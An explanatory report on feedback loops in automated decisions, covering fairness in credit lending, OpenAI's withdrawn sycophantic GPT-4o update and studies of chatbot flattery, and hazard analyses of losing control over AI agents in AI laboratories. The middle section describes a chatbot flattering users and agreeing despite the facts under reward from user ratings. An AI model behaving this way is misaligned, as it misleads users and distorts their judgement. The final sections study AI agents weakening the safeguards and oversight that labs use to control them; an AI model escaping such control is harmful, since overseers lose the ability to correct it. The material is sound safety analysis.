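| 60 | +6.75 | −25 |
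| 80 | −0.75 | −55 |
| 100 | −8.25 | −85 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank approves 20 applicants from the group. A rule that raised this to 40 would help the group. At 60 approvals, the group would gain less than it does without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 80, its average score would fall, which they call active harm.

Demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. The bank could comply by lending less to the majority, but that is expensive when the minority is small. Suppose the majority makes up 82% of applicants and the minority 18%, and 80% of the majority repay with probability 90%. If the bank raises the approval rate for both groups from 60% to 80%, then for every 100 applicants it earns 8.2 units more from the majority and loses 5.4 on the minority. The bank therefore approves 80% of both groups,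 which lowers the average credit score of the minority, the group the rule is meant to protect.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. Demographic parity, which requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate, lowered the Black group's average score when the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repayment. This decline did not occur when the loss was ten times the profit. The bank then required a repayment probability of about 91% and lent so little that even the equalised rate stayed below the level at which the group's average score would fall.

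Another rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay. It did not lower the average score in either case, but Liu and colleagues prove that it can in others, and that it can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. To apply the rule, a lender must also know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid, which it cannot learn from its own records.

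These results assume that the bank knows each applicant's repayment probability. When a bank underestimates a group's repayment, it lends the group too little, and Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules then help in a wider range of cases. Group A, which the bank wrongly refuses, is an extreme case. Each loan would raise the borrower's expected score by 52.5 points, and a rule that forced the bank to lend to the group would also produce repayment records that reveal the bank's mistake. The model leaves out this second benefit because it covers only one round of lending. It also assumes that a refusal doesn't change an applicant's score.

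Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank chooses the approval rate that most improves a group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the table, a bank willing to lose 5 units would make 40 approvals. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related idea for training a classifier under limits on delayed harm. The method requires a measure of how an earlier model's decisions later affected each person, so someone must first build a way to collect that feedback.

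### A forecast that makes itself true

Pagan and colleagues describe an outcome loop in which a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a forecast *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome.

Suppose 6% of a group would default at the basic interest rate, and each percentage point in the bank's forecast leads to an increase in interest that adds 0.4 points to the default rate:

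actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × forecast

The bank first forecasts a default rate of 6% and then observes 8.4%. It retrains, forecasts 8.4% and observes 9.4%. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual rate both approach 10%, where they agree. An auditor would then find the forecast accurate, although the bank's interest rates caused four of the ten percentage points.

The loop gain here is 0.4, meaning that each extra point in the forecast default rate adds 0.4 points to actual defaults, so the forecasts settle. If each point added more than one point to defaults, the forecasts would climb until the bank reached a ceiling on interest or began to refuse the group. Refusing the group would lock in an estimate that the bank's own interest rates had produced, because there would be no new repayment records to correct it.

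### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues extend this calculation to models with many parameters. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that appear after a lender deploys the model. Training minimises a loss, which measures prediction error. Each time the lender retrains, it chooses the parameters with the lowest loss on the data from the previous model. Three numbers determine whether this settles:

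- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance δ, their data differ by at most ε · δ. The distance between data sets is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
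- The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point, which keeps the best parameters from moving far.

These numbers combine in one trip round the loop. A change of δ in the model moves the data by at most εδ, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεδ. With curvature of at least γ, the lowest point then moves by at most βεδ/γ. The loop gain is therefore no more than

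ε · β / γ

If ε is smaller than γ/β, this bound is below 1, and retraining converges to a single *performatively stable* model, one that further retraining does not change. In the interest rate example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so the formula gives the gain of 0.4 found above.

Convergence can still be slow in calendar time. With a gain of 0.5, seven rounds reduce an initial deviation to less than a hundredth of its size, but a gain of 0.9 requires 44. In the credit data that Liu and colleagues used, the observation period for defaults was 18 to 24 months. If a lender waited two years for the results of each model before retraining, that reduction would take 14 years at the lower gain and 88 at the higher.

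Perdomo and colleagues show that every condition is needed by constructing, for each one, a case in which retraining never settles without it. Retraining can fail to settle when a small change in the forecast causes an abrupt change in outcomes. Suppose a lender lends so generously when it forecasts a default risk below 50% that everyone defaults, but so carefully at any higher forecast that everyone repays. With each retraining, its forecast will switch between 0 and 100%. Real lenders are less extreme, but an approval cut-off also creates jumps, because a tiny change in score can turn a refusal into an approval.

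The convexity condition fails for the wrongly refused group A because the lender has no new data on it. Changing the group's estimate does not change the loss on the new data, so the curvature in that direction is zero. A modeller can restore the curvature by adding a penalty for large parameters, but the penalty alone then determines the group's estimate, which may be wrong.

### A credit simulation, and stable models that are bad

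Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on a public data set of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They let simulated applicants adjust three of ten recorded features to look safer: their use of credit lines, the number of lines they had open and the number of their property loans. A larger ε made these features easier to adjust, so applicants changed them more, but their true risk of default stayed the same.

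Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. The simulation had a γ of about 0.054 and a β of at least 2, so the theorem required an ε below about 0.027. Only one tested value, 0.01, met this condition. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts the model a little at a time, which also converged for small ε even though none of the tested values met its stricter theoretical condition. The bound on the loop gain is therefore cautious, and a lender that exceeds it may still see its model converge.

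In the simulation, the lender sees every applicant's outcome, even for those it would have turned down, so refusals do not cause any loss of feedback. We can therefore learn little from the simulation's success about the lock-in in group A.

A model can also be stable without being good. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which can stand for two equally large groups of applicants. Without the forecasts' influence, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. Each forecast then moves its group's default rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the forecast's own distance from 50%.

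| Model | Forecast default rates | Actual default rates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the forecasts had any influence | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable under retraining | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest error exaggerates the difference between the groups. Its forecasts drive more of the riskier group into default, which makes that group's outcomes more certain and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively optimal, but it minimises only the lender's prediction error. A lender that learned to anticipate its own influence on borrowers could treat risky ones worse than a lender that only retrained its model.

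Stability does not guarantee a low error either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data react weakly to the model. When the data react more strongly, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example, with a gain bound between one half and 1, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error on the data it produces.

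### Equal treatment and equal impact

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, apply the control loop to anti-discrimination law. They define equal treatment as everyone receiving the same decision in one pass through the loop. Equal impact requires each person's average outcome over many passes to settle at a value that is the same for everyone and does not depend on the starting point.

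In one example, a lender offers up to $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. This is equal treatment, but people with low incomes are more likely to default on a loan of that size and lose access to credit. If the limit were instead three times a person's salary, poorer applicants would get smaller loans but might repay them and build a credit history. This limit treats people unequally to bring their long-run results closer together.

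If richer borrowers have a 2% chance of defaulting each year, poorer ones have a 10% chance, and a single default ends eligibility, then 82% of the richer and 35% of the poorer are still eligible after ten years. Eventually everyone has defaulted once and all the long-run averages equal zero, so the definition can hold even though the groups' experience differs for decades.

Now suppose the lender readmits a fifth of the excluded each year. The share of people eligible for credit approaches

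readmission rate / (readmission rate + default rate)

which is 91% for the richer group and 67% for the poorer. It makes no difference whether a person started out eligible or excluded. The loop has a unique stationary distribution, a spread of people across states that another pass leaves unchanged and that the loop approaches from any start. Mathematicians call such a loop uniquely ergodic. The property makes long-run averages predictable, but here they become equal only if the default rates do too, for instance through income-linked limits.

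Because group A can become locked in, its long-run approval rate depends on the lender's starting records. If the lender begins with 15 repayments in 20 records, the long-run rate is zero. With 18 repayments, the lender approves the group's members and would probably go on doing so. For decisions with a finite number of states, according to Zhou and colleagues, the loop is uniquely ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and is not trapped in a fixed cycle. Group A fails the first requirement because no sequence of events leads from refusal back to approval.

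The simulation followed 1,000 invented households from 2002 to 2020, with incomes drawn from the US Census Bureau's figures for Black, white and Asian households. The lender offered mortgages of 3.5 times a household's income and retrained its scorecard every year on income and past defaults. Over five runs, average default rates fell towards a similar level for all three groups.

Several features of the simulation favoured this result. The lender approved everyone in the first two years, so it began with records on every household and no group could start in a lock-in. Each household's income was redrawn every year, so poverty rarely lasted. Default rates cover only granted mortgages, so similar rates do not establish similar access to credit. In Zhou and colleagues' example scorecard, a household with an income of $15,000 or less falls below the cut-off even with a perfect repayment record.

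### How steering the total can fix individual shares

Many controllers regulate a total without specifying who contributes to it. A bank aiming for a 3% default rate might raise its credit-score cut-off each quarter in proportion to the excess over 3%. The cut-off then reflects the sum of all past errors, which engineers call integral action. It is popular because the correction keeps growing until the error disappears. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) showed that integral action can keep the total on target while making each participant's share depend on the controller's starting state.

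A hypothetical bank wants two of its four customers to have a loan at any time and can change only the length of the loans it offers. Two customers want loans of more than five years, and the other two want shorter ones. Each month the bank changes the length in proportion to the difference between the number of borrowers and two. If it starts with ten-year loans, the two who want long loans borrow, the difference is zero, and the length never changes. If it starts with one-year loans, the other two borrow, and again the length never changes. The bank meets its target in both cases, so it has no reason to notice that its first offer determined who gets credit.

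*On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (2017) gives an example with four agents and a target of two, where the starting state can still matter greatly even though the agents react randomly. A later theorem in *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (2021) implies that such dependence is not rare. A loop with integral action cannot be uniquely ergodic if the participants' actions, the target and the weights of the moving-average filter on the feedback are all rational numbers. Loan decisions coded as 0 and 1 easily fit that description. Losing unique ergodicity does not by itself make the differences between people large. Fioravanti and colleagues also found that the problem can be remedied for certain kinds of participants and filters by using a stable controller, in which the influence of old errors fades. In those cases, the shares are always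 predictable.

Proving these properties by hand is difficult, so Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025) released *humancompatible.interconnect*, open-source software that tests for them. The user describes each part of the loop in code, including how people might react to the system's output. The software simulates two copies of the loop from different starting states and estimates the factor by which the distance between them changes in one step, averaged over people's random reactions. If this factor stays below some fixed number less than 1 for every pair of states, the loop has a unique stationary distribution.

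This is the random counterpart of a loop gain below 1. A loop that multiplies the distance by 1.2 half the time and by 0.6 the other half passes the test, because the average is 0.9. Since the software estimates the factor from simulations, a good result is evidence but not proof. Nazarov and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation, and they did not test the software on credit data. The software's results depend on the user's description of how people react, which is often the least certain part of a lending model.

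### Lending to a random sample of refused applicants

The most direct way to end the lock-in is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. Any positive chance of approval, however small, makes it possible for the group to escape permanent refusal. Suppose the lender approves 5% of group A, or five people a year. If nine of the first ten borrowers repay, which is the average result, the estimate rises from 15 in 20 to 24 in 30, exactly the 80% cut-off. The chance that at least nine of ten repay is 74%, so the lender will probably resume normal lending to the group as soon as it has two years of results.

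The lender has to record each applicant's chance of approval so that it can weight the repayment results, as Ensign and colleagues weighted the results of police patrols.

If a lender approves applicants at random from a group whose true repayment rate is 70%, it loses half a unit per loan on average. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average, so lending to such people to gather information would tend to harm them. It therefore makes sense to sample mostly from just below the cut-off. That would find small errors more safely, but it would miss groups that the model has scored far too low.

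A lottery may give two identical applicants different answers. This violates equal treatment as Zhou and colleagues define it, because their definition requires equal outcomes. Nazarov and colleagues require equal *expected* outcomes, which a lottery satisfies if everyone in a group has the same odds.

### Estimates, smaller loans and outside records

Lenders can estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, which the industry calls reject inference. In a simple version, the lender assumes that refused applicants would have repaid like accepted ones with similar records. This can work if some applicants with similar records received loans and the lender's decisions depended only on recorded information. It fails if a loan officer turned people down for unrecorded reasons, because the refused applicants then differ from the accepted ones in ways the data do not show.

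Group A has no recently accepted applicants to compare with. Suppose the lender fills the gap by adding 100 invented records with the 75% repayment rate its own model forecasts. The estimate does not change, but it now rests on 120 records instead of 20, and correcting it would take about 60 real loans instead of 10. This form of reject inference makes the lock-in harder to escape, even though the lender appears to have more data.

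A lender can also start with a small loan and raise the limit after each repayment. This creates a repayment record and limits the lender's loss, though a default might still badly damage the borrower's score. The record may also be misleading, since someone who repays $500 may be unable to repay $50,000. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, default rates converged when credit limits were linked to income. But the simulation had no comparison group with a flat limit, so other features of the model may have caused the convergence. It also did not test limits that rise with repayment.

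Outside data play the same role as residents' calls in the policing model. If another bank lent to members of group A, its repayment records could correct the estimate without any experiment. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) quantifies a related benefit for retraining. If a share α of the influence on the data does not come from the lender's model, the bound on the loop gain falls to

(1 − α) · ε · β / γ

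so a bound of 1.2 becomes 0.84 when α is 0.3, and retraining is certain to settle. But outside records help only if other lenders make different mistakes. If every bank buys the same credit score and uses a similar cut-off, they all refuse the same people, and a shared database has no more information about those people than a single bank does.

### How much of the evidence is simulated

The studies of credit loops combine real data with invented behaviour, and the invented part is usually the feedback itself.

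| Study | Real data | What the researchers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Credit scores from 2003 and later defaults | Score changes after loans, the bank's profits and losses, no effect of refusal |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Records of 18,357 borrowers | How applicants change their features |
| Zhou and colleagues | US incomes by race, 2002 to 2020 | The households, their repayments and the lender's rules |
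| Nazarov and colleagues | None on credit | The whole loop |

None of these four studies followed a lender's refused applicants or measured a loop gain in a working credit market. The theorems hold under their assumptions, and the lock-in follows from simple arithmetic once a lender relies only on its own records. But how many creditworthy people real lenders shut out this way depends on how often lenders make exceptions, buy outside data or replace their models.

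A lender could estimate a single group's repayment rate at modest cost by approving a random sample of its applicants. If the true rate is 90%, about 35 such loans would typically give a 95% confidence interval that stays above the 80% cut-off. If the true rate is only 70%, the lender would lose about 17 units on them, roughly the yearly profit on 35 loans to a group that repays at 90%. The results would take up to two years, and a scoring model with thousands of distinct applicant profiles would need many such samples.

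## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

Unlike a lender, which gets little feedback on the applicants it refuses, OpenAI gets plenty on its chatbot, ChatGPT, because users can mark answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But users may give a thumbs-up because an answer pleases them, not only because it is right. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for the tendency to agree with users or flatter them despite the facts. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

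### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in the week of the withdrawal and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

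OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresh data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights of the signals or reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

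An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 5 points higher on user ratings. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

5w − 3(1 − w) = 8w − 3

At w = 0.30, the frank answer wins by 0.6 points. A change that raises w to 0.35 still leaves it ahead by 0.2. Two such changes together raise w to 0.40, and the flattering answer wins by 0.2. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but in this example the separate tests would show no problem. It could show up only in a test of the combined model that measured flattery.

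### What the release review measured

OpenAI did test the combined model, through four channels.

| Channel | What it measured | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that OpenAI mentions |
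| A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these channels specifically tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at OpenAI were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release checks. OpenAI therefore had a target for sycophancy but no feedback channel dedicated to it.

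The A/B test had a further weakness, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to please raters will do well in a test that uses their ratings, so the test was only partly an independent check on the training.

Only the expert testers reported trouble, and they did so vaguely. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against good evaluation results and happy users, and chose to launch. In STPA's terms, the release was a control action given in a situation where it does harm, and one cause was a process model that left out sycophancy. OpenAI now calls the decision wrong. But testers may have doubts about many versions that turn out fine, and the accounts do not show how often such doubts had been justified before.

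### A fast loop and a slow loop

Sycophancy can feed two reinforcing loops, the faster of which runs within conversations. A user suggests an idea and the chatbot agrees. The user becomes more confident and states the idea more strongly, and the chatbot agrees again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) observes that a user who asks whether films are getting longer will probably get an affirming answer, as will one who asks whether they are getting shorter. ChatGPT's memory can carry this loop from one conversation into the next. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

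In the slow loop, users rate answers, the ratings shape the training of the next model, and users then rate that model's answers. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so each cycle takes a couple of months. Restoring the earlier version reversed the last cycle, but not any conclusions users had drawn from their conversations in the meantime.

The slow loop can increase sycophancy only if users prefer sycophantic answers, and the fast loop can do so only if those answers change what users think. Researchers have tested both conditions.

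### Whether people prefer agreement

The results depend on what agreement is compared with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with disapproval. In one of the paper's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

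A neutral chatbot is a fairer comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. In another experiment, with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on validation and recognition of strengths, but not significantly higher on practical advice and new perspectives.

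Ordinary chatbots are already fairly sycophantic, and making them more so does little to raise users' approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with the chatbot and another 198 use its feedback on their emails. Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the default, and they rated two versions told to be more sycophantic no better than the default. In an experiment with 1,510 people, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable.

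Users' approval seems to rise as a chatbot agrees with them more, up to roughly the level of current models, and then to flatten or fall. If so, the slow loop would settle at the amount of sycophancy that users like best rather than run away. April's A/B test fits this account poorly, since its users seemed to like a model that OpenAI later judged far too agreeable. They may have liked other changes in the update, or the test may have been too short for the flattery to become annoying.

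The level of sycophancy that users like best may make a model much less accurate. Naveed and Fain also tested how well the model kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for something else. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. User ratings would not push a company to close the 22-percentage-point gap between the first two, because users preferred the default.

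### Effects on judgement

In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, people the chatbot had endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people it had condemned. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted the writer less than those who believed a human had, but endorsement influenced them just as much.

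These experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

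The best evidence against a strong fast loop comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who included a control condition without a chatbot. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or whether to share it with a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. Of the default chatbot's arguments, 62% supported that leaning. Even so, the conversations moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 experts surveyed for the study, 82% had expected the opposite.

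A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the arguments were supportive, removed this benefit but did not push people significantly further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even an agreeable chatbot raises considerations that people had overlooked. But their conversations lasted at most four minutes, and most people have less pride at stake in an investment puzzle than in a quarrel with a friend. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and neither shows what happens over many rounds.

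Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, with those in the chatbot groups discussing personal matters every other day. Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. However, the group using the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

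### When the people being influenced are also the sensor

Clicks on a news feed still measure engagement even if the feed changes its readers' tastes. ChatGPT's users are both part of the controlled process, since the company wants to help them, and the source of the ratings that serve as feedback on whether it has succeeded. An answer can therefore raise its score by influencing the person who rates it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly defines sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving the answers.

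One result from the three-week study shows how such a sensor can drift, its reading rising while the thing it measures stays the same. Participants felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. But the software wiped its record after every conversation, so the chatbot could not have got to know them better.

A weighting method like Ensign and colleagues' could correct for which users choose to rate answers, but not for a rating that the answer itself has influenced. Collecting ratings from all 500 million users would not correct for that influence either.

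Asking users about sycophancy directly might reveal some of what a thumbs-up misses. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on traits such as uncritical agreement, and those designed to be highly sycophantic scored 2.3 standard deviations above the others. Users can therefore supply some of the missing information, but they may not volunteer it, since many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

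Some of the harm falls on people who give no rating, such as the friend who never receives an apology. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, warns that police officers might favour report-drafting software that makes their use of force sound justified, while the people they arrest have no say in its ratings. Laperruque offers no measurements of such tools.

### What OpenAI changed

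After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some versions early. The sycophancy tests would provide a feedback channel the company had lacked, and the greater weight on behaviour and expert judgement would make it less likely to let good A/B results override testers' concerns.

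Two further promises in OpenAI's first account are less convincing. The company wanted to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but Ibrahim and colleagues' participants kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful throughout the three weeks. The harm showed up in how they felt about other people, which a survey about the chatbot would not measure. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several personalities, but more than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the sycophantic one.

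Later measurements do not show a clear improvement across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. The absence of a clear rise at least counts against a runaway. Their test covers only the first reply to a decision problem, so it could miss progress in long or emotional conversations. In one of Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, the default GPT-5.4-mini still agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version.

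Neither study tested the withdrawn update, so they cannot show how much better OpenAI's later models are. Sycophancy also predates that update. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, before the update (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, preprint, 2025).

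Naveed and Fain made their model more accurate under pressure by changing its instructions, without retraining it. A company could do the same today, but it would have to release a version its users like less.

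## Hazard analyses of AI laboratories that use their own AI agents

OpenAI noticed the flattery in its April 2025 update only after release, because none of its checks measured it. Hazard analysis is a way to look for such gaps before an accident. Two recent studies apply Leveson's version of it to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. AI laboratories use these agents on their own software, including the software that trains, tests and monitors other models, so an agent's mistake can weaken the safeguards meant to catch later mistakes.

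Both studies deal with *loss of control*, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The researchers relied on published documents, an invented case and their own expert judgement. They did not observe a laboratory or give probabilities.

### Causes of lost control, part by part

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) start from a simple loop in which people oversee a process that contains a deployed AI system. They then examine how the properties of advanced AI could make each part of the loop fail.

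| Part of the loop | Possible causes of lost control |
|---|---|
| Controller's rules for choosing actions | The law lags behind the technology and sets no limits, or the operator relaxes its limits after a quiet period |
| Controller's process model | The operator misjudges the system's goals or abilities, or does not notice that an update has changed them |
| Controlled process | The AI system does not carry out a command, for instance because its designers optimised it for only some of their goals |
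| Actuators, which put commands into effect | A correction changes the system in unexpected ways |
| Sensors, which report back | Reports are wrong or incomplete, or there are too many for people to read |
| Delays | The AI system acts faster than people can assess what it is doing, or a correction takes too long to reach it |

An operator that relaxes its limits after a period without a serious accident may be mistaking luck for safety. If such an accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is still a 59% chance of five years without one.

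An operator's process model may underestimate an AI system, leading the operator to apply safeguards that are too weak, or overestimate it, leading the operator to rely on it for tasks it cannot do. Barrett and colleagues also consider a case in which an AI system ignores a command because carrying it out would cause harm, and the operator makes the situation more dangerous by enforcing the command.

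The resulting table traces each kind of failure back to a property of AI. Safety analysts can use its rows as prompts in STPA's fourth step, when they look for explanations of an unsafe control action. The table may also help regulators decide where to intervene if they read it from cause to effect.

### From a general cause to a missed bomb threat

Barrett and colleagues try out their table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor the chats of terrorism suspects. The agent flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and intelligence officers act on the flags. Supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with threats they hear about from other sources. They can change the terms the agent looks for, update the agent or take it out of service.

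One row of the general table concerns dependence on AI. Applied to the agency, it reads as follows.

| | General row | Surveillance case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system violates a safety constraint | A bomb threat goes unidentified |
| Unsafe control action | The controller does not restrict the system | Supervisors do not correct the agent or withdraw it |
| Part at fault | The controller's rules for choosing actions | The same |
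| Explanation | The system operates with inadequate constraints | The agent flags the wrong conversations, but supervisors depend on it and leave it running |
| Underlying property of AI | Its high value creates dependency | The same |

The feedback channel works in this scenario. The supervisors could see the agent's mistakes and correct them, so better monitoring would not help. The agency would need another way to do the work while the agent is out of service, such as enough trained staff to take over.

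In other scenarios the supervisors do not know about the mistakes. Their sample of unflagged conversations then serves the same purpose as a lender's random loans to refused applicants, but missed threats are much rarer than creditworthy applicants. If one in 100,000 unflagged conversations contains a missed threat, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including one, and the agency would need to sample about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Comparing the flags with threats known from other sources is more efficient, because every such threat tests whether the agent flags real threats.

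Barrett and colleagues found their table straightforward to use, but they applied it to a case they had invented. They did not compare the table with other methods, and they do not claim that it is the best method or that it finds every danger.

They also exclude several kinds of system that matter in an AI laboratory:

- systems with several AI agents,
- systems that improve themselves or change their own training,
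- systems that no single controller oversees, and
- controllers made up of people and AI together.

The analysis treats management and regulators only as sources of safety constraints. Barrett and colleagues note that there can be no evidence yet on whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's. They are somewhat encouraged that a chief executive can control a company that is collectively far more capable than any one person. But they add that AI may differ from a company in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive. They argue that trying to draw a system's control structure might at least reveal, before anyone built the system, that nobody could control it.

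### A laboratory reconstructed from public documents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more complicated case, a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. In this paper, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Sean Fillingham worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

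In *Unsafe at any AUC*, safety researchers Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future AI, especially when these distract from how accidents arise in real organisations. This objection to the topic hardly applies to Carlucci and colleagues' definition, which covers agents that laboratories already use.

Carlucci and colleagues based their description of the company on laws and on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. They assumed that it already has substantial safeguards: at least some of its agents work in restricted environments, software monitors their activity, and people normally review code before it enters the shared codebase. They then examined which dangers remain.

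Carlucci and colleagues list six losses the company could suffer, including lost revenue and a damaged reputation. They concentrate on the loss of trade secrets and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They concede that leaving out harm to the public appears to understate the stakes, but they want to keep the company's losses separate from society's. Dobbe's reading of the Dutch benefits scandal suggests that an analysis for a regulator would have to start with different losses.

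Carlucci and colleagues give no probabilities because they see no sound way to estimate them. Nobody has broken down loss of control into steps with measurable frequencies, there has been no catastrophic case to count, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still immature. The list of dangers also depends on the analyst, since others could reasonably divide the company into different controllers. They therefore offer their results as candidates for a laboratory to check against its own records.

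### Responsibilities that outsiders cannot trace

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods in parallel. One of them, STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), searches a system's written concept for incomplete control loops, unassigned responsibilities and poor coordination. Laboratories do not publish such a concept, so the researchers compiled one from public material. It has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. Four of the relationships have no named controller, and five have no stated feedback channel.

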